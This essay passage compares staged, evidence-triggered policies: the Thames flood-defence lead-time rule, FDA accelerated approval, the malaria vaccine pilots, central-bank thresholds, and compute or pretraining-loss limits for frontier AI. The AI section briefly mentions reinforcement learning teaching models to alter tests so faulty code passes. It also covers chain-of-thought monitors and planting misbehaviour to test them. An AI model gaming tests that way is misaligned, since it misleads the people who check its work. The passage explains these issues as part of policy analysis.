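The construction zones are different, because by November the DMV knew about the problem and had seen one fix fail. After an earlier incident, it could have announced that, for example, two more incursions within six months would end driverless freeway trips. Waymo would have known what it stood to lose, and the public could have checked whether the DMV kept its word. The DMV could also have set the conditions for lifting the restriction in advance. Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026) says that the restriction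 will remain until Waymo proves it has fixed the problems, which leaves open how many months or miles without an incursion would count as proof.

### The Thames Estuary plan

California can keep a car off the road while it waits for evidence, but the Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, has no such control over the sea. It also has to decide very early. After a disastrous flood in 1953, the Thames Barrier and the other defences that now protect London took 30 years to plan and build. GIZ (2024), the German development agency, estimates a lead time of 20 to 30 years for another major change.

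In its *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014), first published in 2012, the Environment Agency chose to maintain and improve the existing defences for about 60 years, and to leave the larger decision about what follows until it knew more. The plan rejects making one very large investment straight away as expensive and environmentally damaging. Such an investment would also have been a "white elephant" if the sea rose more slowly than predicted.

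Planners had four main ways to continue: improving the existing defences further, storing flood water on marshes, building a new barrier, or having a barrier with locks for ships. They call each possible sequence of measures a pathway. The pathways for improving the present barrier and for building a new one were identical until 2070, so the early work was useful for either. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes a framework for switching between pathways as climate projections change.

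The agency monitors ten indicators to know when to switch. Several are physical, such as the average sea level, the height of storm tides, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. Others cover building on the floodplain and public attitudes to flooding. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten.

Some of the indicators have thresholds. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reports that the existing defences can cope with about half a metre of sea-level rise, and that further improvements become necessary at about 1 metre and 1.5 metres. The barrier also reaches its limit at an average of 50 closures a year, because engineers need time between closures to maintain it. The Environment Agency based that figure on the barrier operators' experience and on reliability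 studies from 2003 to 2009. Planners were still using a limit of 70 in 2008.

The closure limit was tested early, in the winter of 2013/14, when the barrier closed more than 50 times and London's mayor called for a review. The agency replied that the limit was an average over time, so one stormy winter did not exceed it. Averaging makes sense for a measure that varies widely from year to year. But a threshold of this kind should also state how many years go into the average, or officials can always wait for another year of data.

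According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first ten-year review moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding the barrier's long-term future from 2050 to 2040. The review also found that the costs and benefits of the options had become more similar, so the agency kept all the options open.

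The required heights of the Thames flood walls stay the same when the dates for raising them change. According to *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the Environment Agency brings the work forward if projections worsen. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, takes effect by calendar date.

The plan still leaves room for judgement. By 2040 officials must weigh costs, environmental effects and technical problems, with no formula for choosing between the options. Waiting also has a drawback, because until they choose they need land rights for every option in an area where many others want to build.

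### The lead-time rule

In *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008), two of the people who worked on the plan show how to find the latest safe date for a decision. They start from the level at which a new defence must be working and estimate how fast the sea is rising towards it. They then count back by the time needed to plan and build the defence. During that time the sea keeps rising by the yearly rate multiplied by the number of years, so the decision has to come at least that far below the danger level:

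trigger level = danger level − (rate of change × lead time)

Suppose a barrier stops being adequate once the sea has risen by 100 centimetres, the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 30 years. The trigger for starting the replacement is then a rise of 100 − (1 × 30) = 70 centimetres. If officials waited until the sea had risen by 100 centimetres, it would have risen by 130 by the time the new barrier opened, and the city would have had inadequate protection for 30 years.

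The trigger should also allow for the time between reviews. If reviews are five years apart, the sea might pass 70 centimetres just after one review and rise another 5 before the next. The trigger should therefore be 65 centimetres, or 60 if reviews are ten years apart.

The rate of change is the least certain number in the calculation. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) assumes a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100, but planners designed it to adapt to as much as 2.7 metres. If officials in the example decided at 70 centimetres and the rate then doubled, the sea would reach the danger level after 15 years, with the new barrier half finished. A trigger based on the faster rate would be 100 − (2 × 30) = 40 centimetres. If the sea then kept rising at the slower rate, the new barrier would open 30 years early.

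Ramsbottom and Reeder recommend deciding at the earlier point to allow for the uncertainty. That makes sense for London, where a flood would cost far more than a barrier that opens too soon. Where starting too early would cost more than starting too late, a trigger closer to the best estimate would be better.

Officials can also shorten the lead time through early design work and land purchases. If these cut it from 30 years to 20, the trigger in the example rises from 70 centimetres to 80, and officials have ten more years of measurements before they commit to the main expense. This preparation is often worth paying for even if the barrier is never built because officials, like the forest owner, gain from keeping an option open.

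The rule assumes that planners can forecast the measure over the whole lead time, which is easier for sea level than for the abilities of AI models. If the rise is accelerating, planners should subtract the rise they expect during construction, because multiplying today's rate by 30 would underestimate it. Ramsbottom and Reeder warn that monitoring may not reveal a change until it is too late to respond, and advise planners to stay in close touch with climate scientists as well.

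Lead times can also turn out longer than planners expected. The 2023 update moved the decision on the barrier ten years earlier because the agency wanted more time for planning and approval before construction. The date for having the chosen option in operation stayed at 2070, so the agency had in effect raised its allowance from 20 years to 30.

Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August 2026 that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates are closing more often than expected. Replacing it would cost at least £20 billion, according to IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*. With a lead time of 30 years, the decision would be due between 2020 and 2030 instead of by 2040. Higher walls upstream could let the barrier stay open for more of the high tides,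 but the deadline for raising them is 2050, when the barrier may already need replacing.

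## Deciding what is allowed while the evidence is gathered

London's existing flood defences protect the city while planners wait for better evidence, but patients with an untreatable disease have no such protection. Until researchers finish studying a new drug, a regulator must either allow it provisionally, which exposes those patients to a drug that may not work, or withhold it, which denies them one that may save their lives.

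The choice also affects how soon the evidence arrives. A company that can sell its product during the study keeps earning until the result comes in, so if it expects a bad result, it gains from delay. Patients who can get the product from their doctor also have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. A company that can't sell until the study is done gains from finishing quickly, provided it expects to make money afterwards.

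To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose a treatment has a 60 per cent chance of working. Each year of use is worth 10 if it works and −6 if it doesn't, because of side effects and wasted money. The regulator follows the study's result as soon as it arrives.

| Default during the study | Length of the study | Expected value over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 3 years | 40.8 |
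| Hold | 3 years | 30 |
| Permit | 8 years | 28.8 |
| Hold | 6 years | 12 |

If the study takes three years either way, permission is better whenever the treatment has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of working. But if permission causes the study to take eight years, a hold with a prompt study is slightly better. A hold with a slow study is the worst of the four options.

The sums assume that the regulator can withdraw the treatment and that the harm then stops, as it does with many drugs.

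### Accelerated approval in the United States

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has provisionally permitted some drugs through accelerated approval. This route is meant for serious conditions, particularly those with no good alternative treatment. The company must show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients. It can then sell the drug, but it must run a confirmatory trial to verify that benefit.

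Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) tracks 90 cancer drug approvals granted between 2012 and 2020, counting each use of a drug separately. By the end of November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 (57 per cent) to regular approval. Another 16 (18 per cent) had been withdrawn, and 23 (26 per cent) still had no verified benefit.

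The 57 per cent figure overstates how often a trial showed that patients lived longer. Only 25 of the 51 converted approvals had evidence of longer survival, and the FDA again relied on surrogate endpoints for the other 26. A drug can help people without lengthening their lives, but the surrogates common in cancer trials predict both survival and quality of life only weakly or moderately.

Early access still did a lot of good. Naci and colleagues estimate that it gave patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, about 76,000 extra years of life by the end of 2022, compared with the FDA holding all 90 approvals back until the trials were complete. Three of the approvals accounted for more than two-thirds of that gain. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per extra year of life, which is more than the $100,000 to $150,000 that US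 analysts usually count as good value.

Much of the poor value comes from the length of the provisional period. The breast cancer drugs that lengthened survival took an average of 16 months to be converted to full approval or withdrawn, while those that did not took 36 months, so more patients received the less effective drugs. When Naci and colleagues capped early access in their model at 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life fell by about a third.

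### Makena

Makena, a synthetic hormone injection, shows how long a provisional permission can outlast the evidence for it. The FDA approved it in 2011 for pregnant women who had already had a premature birth. According to Fortune (2023), the approval relied on a small study suggesting that the drug made another premature birth less likely.

Results from Makena's confirmatory trial came out in 2019 and showed no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. The final decision took effect on 6 April 2023 and also covered eight generic versions (FDA notice, 2023). By then Makena had been on the market for 12 years, including more than three after the trial failed. Its possible side effects include blood clots and depression.

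This was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug it had approved on promising early data off the market. In earlier cases, the companies withdrew their drugs once the agency made its intentions clear. A manufacturer that refused could keep selling throughout the dispute, much like the maker of the German migraine app that went to court.

The lack of an alternative also makes withdrawal harder. Craven's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (2023) quotes the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, calling it "tragic" that researchers have found no treatment shown to prevent premature birth, which disproportionately affects Black women. The need for a treatment was a reason to permit Makena early. That need was just as great after the trial failed, although by then there was no good evidence that Makena met it.

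### The 2022 reform

Congress tightened accelerated approval in late 2022. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some companies had not enrolled any patients in their confirmatory trial, or even settled its design, more than a year after approval.

The FDA can now require a company to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. It can also set conditions for the trial, including enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) explains. Companies must report progress about every 180 days. If a company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug's approval without waiting for the trial's result.

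"Under way" needed a definition, since a company could otherwise enrol one patient and stop. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance document, sets three conditions:

- The trial has a completion date that fits its design and reflects diligent work.
- The company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time.
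- The company has started enrolling patients.

The FDA generally intends to refuse accelerated approval until a trial meets these conditions. It may require full enrolment first if it expects recruitment to become very difficult once the drug is on sale. The company proposes its own benchmarks, such as the number of patients recruited by the approval date. If the company misses one, the FDA considers the reason and the plan for catching up, so a missed benchmark doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

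The draft also allows exceptions. For example, a company cannot start testing a drug against an outbreak that has not happened yet, and some diseases are so rare that starting a trial before approval may be impractical. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, was stricter in public. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that he would refuse approval without a trial under way, even for a product shown to be safe and effective.

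Some evidence suggests that starting confirmatory trials early helps. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that they finished sooner when companies began them before accelerated approval. But trials of drugs with larger benefits also finished sooner, and a company confident in its drug may be more willing to start early. The early start may therefore explain only part of the difference.

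The rule also means that a small company may have to raise money for a large trial before it has sold anything, and that patients have to wait while the trial recruits participants. In the invented example, this is worth accepting if the wait is short, because requiring an early start moves the policy from the third row of the table towards the first, which is worth 12 more.

The reform may do less about disputes that arise after a trial has failed. Lawyers writing for JD Supra cite the long Makena proceedings and expect manufacturers will still have ample opportunity to propose solutions before they lose an approval.

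### The malaria vaccine pilots

In 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) had to choose a default for RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine to succeed in a large trial. The trial had enrolled more than 15,000 children in seven African countries. Among those at least five months old at the start, four doses reduced malaria cases by 39 per cent over about four years and severe malaria by 32 per cent.

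The European Medicines Agency gave the vaccine a positive opinion in July 2015. In October, two WHO advisory committees recommended against widespread use and asked for pilots first. A Lancet editorial, *What next for the malaria RTS,S vaccine candidate?* (2015), called this "perhaps unexpected". The European regulator had judged the vaccine's quality and the balance of its risks and benefits, but the WHO also had to consider whether poor countries could deliver it and whether it would save lives.

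The advisers had three concerns. First, children needed a fourth dose more than a year after the third, at an age when they had no other routine vaccinations. Smith reports in *SAGE/MPAC recommendation for Pilot Implementations with RTS,S/AS01* that, by the end of the trial, children who had only three doses had had about as much severe malaria as unvaccinated children.

Second, the trial had not shown that the vaccine prevented deaths. *Insights from modelling malaria vaccines for policy decisions* attributes this to the prompt treatment children received in the trial, which meant that few died, vaccinated or not. But *Public health impact and cost-effectiveness of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* compared four models that accounted for ordinary health care rather than trial care, and estimated that the vaccine would prevent roughly one death for every 200 children fully vaccinated.

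The third concern was safety. Vaccinated children had more meningitis and cerebral malaria, a form of the disease that affects the brain. More vaccinated girls had also died than unvaccinated girls, but this was not true of boys. Smith, who chaired the expert group that advised the committees, said the extra cases of meningitis and cerebral malaria might be due to chance.

Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* is more critical. It points out that researchers found the meningitis and the deaths among girls in speculative analyses after the trial, and that the WHO did not believe the vaccine had caused them. The meningitis cases were unrelated to the timing of the doses, came from only two trial sites and were of different types. Still, there was a precedent for taking the deaths seriously, because in the early 1990s the WHO had stopped recommending a high-dose measles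 vaccine after studies linked it to higher mortality among girls.

The pilots began in 2019 in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. Health ministries divided the pilot regions into 158 areas and randomly chose half of them to introduce the vaccine that year, while the others waited. Under this partial hold, more than 650,000 children had received at least one dose by April 2021. The waiting areas also gave researchers a comparison group, which they would not have had if every area had started at once. The arrangement was hard on families outside the chosen areas, and some parents crossed district lines to get their children a dose.

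### Deciding before the final results

The pilots were to last about four years, but the WHO could decide sooner. In April 2019, the month of the first vaccinations, its advisers endorsed a two-step framework. WHO's *Highlights from the Meeting of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts* (2019) sets out the conditions for each step.

In the first step, as early as 24 months after the pilots began, the WHO could recommend wider use if the pilots had resolved the safety concerns and the trend in either severe malaria or deaths was consistent with a benefit. In the second step, about 50 months after the last country started, the WHO would use the final data to adjust the recommendation and establish the value of the fourth dose.

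The framework also ranked the criteria. According to WHO's *Update on the Malaria Vaccine Implementation Programme* (2019), reassuring safety data were a precondition, and severe malaria could be used as an outcome measure in place of deaths. Countries did not have to reach high coverage with the fourth dose. That dose had been a main reason for the pilots in 2015, but by 2019 the advisers had concluded that children benefited from either three or four doses.

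*Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) reports the results at the first step. The table compares areas that had the vaccine with areas still waiting for it.

| Outcome | Best estimate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 37% fewer admissions | 78% fewer to 79% more |
| Cerebral malaria | 3% more admissions | 39% fewer to 74% more |
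| Effect on deaths, girls compared with boys | 3% less favourable for girls | 12% more favourable to 21% less |
| Severe malaria | 32% fewer admissions | 5% to 51% fewer |
| Deaths from all causes except injury | 9% fewer | 0% to 18% fewer |

The researchers had designed the pilots to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting each safety problem if it was as large as in the original trial. The results for meningitis and girls' deaths were not consistent with problems of that size. The results for cerebral malaria were less certain and could not rule out a problem of that size.

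On 6 October 2021 the WHO recommended the vaccine for children in areas with moderate or high malaria transmission. The framework required the pilots to have "resolved" the safety concerns, but the published summary gives no figure for how much uncertainty could remain, so the advisers had to judge whether the result for cerebral malaria was good enough. Their decision was reasonable, since the best estimate was close to zero and the vaccine clearly reduced severe malaria overall. But someone who read the framework more strictly could have asked for more data.

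Some critics had argued in advance that 24 months was too soon. *WHO's rollout of malaria vaccine in Africa*, an article in the BMJ, recommended judging the vaccine by overall mortality after four to five years. The vaccine passed a test close to this one in the final results, published in 2026. CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids* reports 13 per cent fewer deaths over 46 months (confidence interval 3 to 23 per cent) and a 22 per cent reduction in severe malaria.

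### What the wait cost

Six years passed between the decision to run pilots and the recommendation. *Estimated impact of RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine allocation strategies in sub-Saharan Africa* (Hogan, Winskill and colleagues, 2020) uses a model to estimate that 20 million doses a year would prevent about 14,000 deaths of young children annually, and 30 million doses about 22,000. Multiplying these figures by six gives a rough estimate of 84,000 to 132,000 children who died because of the wait.

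The true number is probably lower, because this assumes that the manufacturer, GSK, could have supplied all those doses from the first day. Doses were scarce when the vaccine was finally recommended, and Works in Progress reported in 2023 that countries had been promised 18 million more over the next few years. At the model's rate of about 0.7 deaths prevented per thousand doses, those 18 million would save about 13,000 children. Supply might have been better without the wait, though, since GSK was preparing a factory in 2015 and paused manufacturing after the decision. A fair range is therefore roughly 13,000 to 130,000 deaths.

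Those who defended the wait had good arguments at the time. The heads of Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, and the Global Fund, which pays for malaria control, called the decision "a smart call" in an article excerpted in KFF's *WHO's Recommendations For Pilot Projects Using World's First Malaria Vaccine*. They cited the unprecedented effort needed to bring children back for all four doses. Médecins Sans Frontières thought the money would do more good spent on existing ways to prevent and treat malaria.

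A vaccine that turned out to harm girls could also have damaged trust in every other childhood vaccine. Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* reports that most researchers now agree the extra study was warranted.

The good final results show that the hold did harm, though they don't prove that waiting was a mistake, because nobody had those results in 2015. The WHO added to the harm by starting the pilots slowly. The first child received a dose three and a half years after the advisers asked for the pilots, so more than half of the six years produced no pilot evidence. If vaccination had begun within a year, the same evidence could have been ready in spring 2019, when the pilots actually began.

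### Who pays, when the study starts and what can come early

Much of that delay came from a lack of money. In October 2015 nobody had agreed to pay for the pilots. Fierce Pharma's *GSK's malaria vaccine hits roadblock as WHO recommends pilot projects* reported that Gavi and the Global Fund, whose leaders praised the decision that month, had not decided whether to support the vaccine. The two organisations eventually funded the evaluation with Unitaid, a global health agency, and GSK donated 10 million doses (Berkley 2021, *As the world's first ever malaria vaccine is approved*).

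A hold usually gives a company a reason to pay for a study quickly, but GSK had promised to sell this vaccine without profit, and its market was poor countries. Young children and their families had the most to gain from an answer, but they could not finance a trial. In such cases, the body that imposes the hold should find money for the study before it announces the decision, or at the latest when it does. The FDA's rule that a trial should be under way before it grants permission makes just as much sense for holds.

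A company with provisional permission can normally pay for the study from its sales, but making it want the result is harder. Deadlines and the threat of withdrawal help. A lower price until the trial succeeds could also help, because the company would lose money by delaying a good result. This does little to hurry a company that expects the trial to fail, so the permission also needs a fixed end date.

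The malaria framework is a useful model for deciding which criteria a product can meet early. The WHO put safety first because a serious harm would have ruled out wider use whatever the benefits. It accepted a drop in severe malaria as an early sign of benefit. The vaccine prevents a larger share of severe malaria cases than of all deaths, many of which have other causes, so its effect on severe malaria is easier to detect. The WHO left the size of the effect on deaths and the value of the fourth dose for later, since neither had to be known exactly before more children could benefit. Looking at the data early adds a chance of being misled by luck, and the threshold has to allow for this.

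The two steps let the WHO decide about two years before the final data were due. Children gained less than two years of protection, because the rollout was slow for other reasons. Even after a second, cheaper vaccine became available in almost unlimited supply, the Center for Global Development estimated that Gavi's plans would take another decade to give all children in malaria-endemic countries access.

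The framework's second step was weaker than its first. It provided for "adjustments or refinements" once the final data arrived, but the published summary does not describe a result that would reverse the recommendation. If the final data had shown no reduction in deaths, or a real excess among girls, the WHO would have had to decide how to respond after many countries had added the vaccine to their routine programmes. The second step also left open how many more deaths higher coverage would prevent, because only about 40 per cent of eligible children had received the fourth dose by 2022.

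## Choosing what to measure

The WHO could treat a fall in severe malaria as an early sign of benefit because severe malaria is what kills many of the children. Other policies have no proxy measure so close to what they care about. A central bank can't observe how much more an economy could produce before prices start to rise, and no instrument shows how dangerous an AI model is. Whoever designs the policy has to pick from imperfect measures, and should ask four things about each one:

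- Does it track what matters, and will it still do so in a few years?
- Can someone with a stake in the result move the number without changing what it stands for?
- Does the same number mean the same thing for every company or country that the policy covers?
- Does it arrive early enough to act on?

### Unemployment and interest rates

By December 2012 the US Federal Reserve had kept its main interest rate close to zero for four years. It wanted households and businesses to know that the rate would stay there, so it promised no increase while unemployment was above 6.5 per cent. The promise held only if the Fed's inflation forecast stayed at or below 2.5 per cent and the public's longer-term expectations of inflation stayed steady. In August 2013 the Bank of England promised not to raise its own rate above 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment fell to 7 per cent. It added three "knockouts",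 two on inflation and one on financial stability, any of which would end the promise early.

Unemployment was a sensible choice of measure. Most people know roughly what it means, and statistics offices compile it, so a central bank can't adjust it to suit its plans. The British figure is also timely, coming out about six weeks after the three months it covers.

Unemployment turned out to be a poor guide to when interest rates should rise. British unemployment was 7.8 per cent in August 2013, and the Bank of England's forecast implied that it would take about three years to reach 7 per cent. The figure published in January 2014 was 7.1 per cent and April's was 6.9, so the fall took eight months. The economy had grown faster than the Bank expected. The Bank had also assumed that firms would meet new demand largely by getting more out of their existing staff, but they hired people instead.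 Output per worker barely grew, pay was rising more slowly than prices, and many part-time workers still wanted full-time jobs.

The US Federal Reserve had expected unemployment to reach 6.5 per cent around the middle of 2015, but it fell below that in April 2014. The rate fell partly because some people had stopped looking for work, and the official measure doesn't count them as unemployed.

Both banks replaced their thresholds shortly before unemployment reached them, the Bank of England in February 2014 and the Fed in March. The Bank said it would look instead at spare capacity, the extra output an economy can produce without pushing up inflation, which it estimated at 1 to 1.5 per cent of national income. The Fed said it would consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial markets.

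Keeping rates low was probably right, since inflation in both countries stayed below target for most of the next two years. The Fed first raised its rate in December 2015, with unemployment at 5 per cent, and the Bank of England in November 2017, with unemployment a little above 4 per cent. But the Bank's new guidance relied on spare capacity, which is closer to what the Bank cares about but much harder to check than whether unemployment is above 7 per cent. Economists can only estimate spare capacity, and they often revise their estimates years later, so nobody outside the Bank could say for sure when it had run out.

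Both banks had said from the start that reaching the threshold would make them reconsider but would not automatically lead to a rise. But a promise loses some of its value if officials can change the measure just before the threshold is reached. A staged policy should therefore state in advance who may replace a measure, on what grounds, and how long before the threshold is reached. The California report on frontier AI, by Bommasani and colleagues, advises policymakers to have a way of changing the metric itself as well as the number attached to it.

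### Training compute

Lawmakers first chose to measure AI models by compute, the number of operations used to train them. A common rule of thumb estimates compute by multiplying the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers set during training) by the number of tokens in its training data (words or fragments of words), and then by six. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26.

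Compute is easy to compare across companies because an operation counts the same in each. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will need before they start it. Large amounts of compute require thousands of chips, which are hard to hide.

Compute thresholds become less reliable as developers find ways to get the same abilities from less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after and 3.7 × 10^24 the year after that. By then, a model with the same abilities and dangers would fall below the European threshold as well as the American one.

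A rule that covered only models above 10^26 operations would have missed some of the most capable models of 2026. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a developer might build a dangerous model on a cluster too small to be monitored. A commenter noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

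Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to keep up with efficiency gains, but they would then have to estimate how fast efficiency is improving. The rule would also cover more and more developers who use compute less efficiently and whose models are far behind the frontier.

### How pretraining loss works

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently been discussing a measure that takes efficiency into account. Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text and code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts the next token after pretraining.

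*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate a model's loss. The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 90 per cent gives a score of 0.11, 50 per cent gives 0.69 and 10 per cent gives 2.30. The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these scores over every token in a test text, and a lower loss is better.

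Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as for a fair coin toss.

The test text has to be new to the model, which could otherwise score well from memory. OpenAI uses code from its own internal codebase that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), its models' loss on this code was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, in 2022, and about 0.76 when they began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The change looks small partly because much of any program, such as closing brackets, is easy to predict,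 so most of the improvement has to come from the harder tokens.

### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI kept these figures private until 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If so, a measure of prediction should register general progress whether people or AI systems do the research.

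Loss has also stayed useful for longer than most tests. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, stopped being useful. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 per cent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting the results. However capable models became, they would never have met a threshold of 95 per cent on MMLU.

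Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He expects today's methods of checking models to work less well as the models improve. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour.

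This is an if-then commitment shared between companies, but it doesn't yet have a threshold. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't propose either number as the limit, and several people at OpenAI quickly clarified that the company wasn't making a specific proposal. He also writes that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can take a falling loss as a warning to expect something new, but can't tell from it whether the new ability will be proving theorems or advising on biological weapons. Karnofsky's tripwires have the opposite problem, because each describes a particular danger that is hard to test for.

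The milestone needs a measure too. Developers could, for example, plant misbehaviour in a set of test runs and count how much of it a new monitor catches. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a hold under this scheme would either last indefinitely or end because the companies lost patience.

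### Similar loss, different abilities

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool and a far better measure of capability than training compute. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies can easily manipulate it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these drawbacks in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*.

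To show what loss misses, Kaplan compared it with a capability index, a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one. It uses a statistical method from exam design to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, so 20 points is about 14 months of progress over that period. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the group, explains that Anthropic's internal version adds many private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

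The table combines the figures from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with the public scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
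| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same as the next two | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 | 142 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index with almost the same loss. Most of that gain came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points worse. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

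The public scores put the models in the same order as Anthropic's index, which matters because Anthropic designed that index itself and sells models that compete with OpenAI's. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is well outside the margin of error, since Epoch AI's ranges are 118 to 131 and 144 to 149. The mismatch is larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the public index rose from 126 to 152.

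In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but capability indices show no matching break in their trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on 5 December to explain this. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, which could affect the indices without affecting loss. For now, nobody can convert a change in loss into a change in ability with much confidence.

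### What a limit on loss would slow

Models would still get better if developers stopped improving pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast, using open-weight models. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the public index rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

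Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the leading companies. If it does, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. An advance that would otherwise take one year would take just under two, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years across the confidence interval. Progress could be faster than his estimate because companies under a cap would also move money and staff from pretraining into work the rule still allowed.

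Kaplan's third drawback is that this shift to scaling up reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text mostly written by people. In reinforcement learning, it learns whatever earns a high score, which can include tricks its developers never intended, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. A limit meant to give people time to understand AI systems could therefore make them harder to understand.

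Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train and then make a large jump as soon as the limit was lifted. Stein-Perlman makes a similar objection and would rather cap the compute companies may use, or require a delay before they deploy a model. Efficiency gains would also weaken a compute cap, but the cap would restrict the experiments that produce those gains.

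### Gaming a limit

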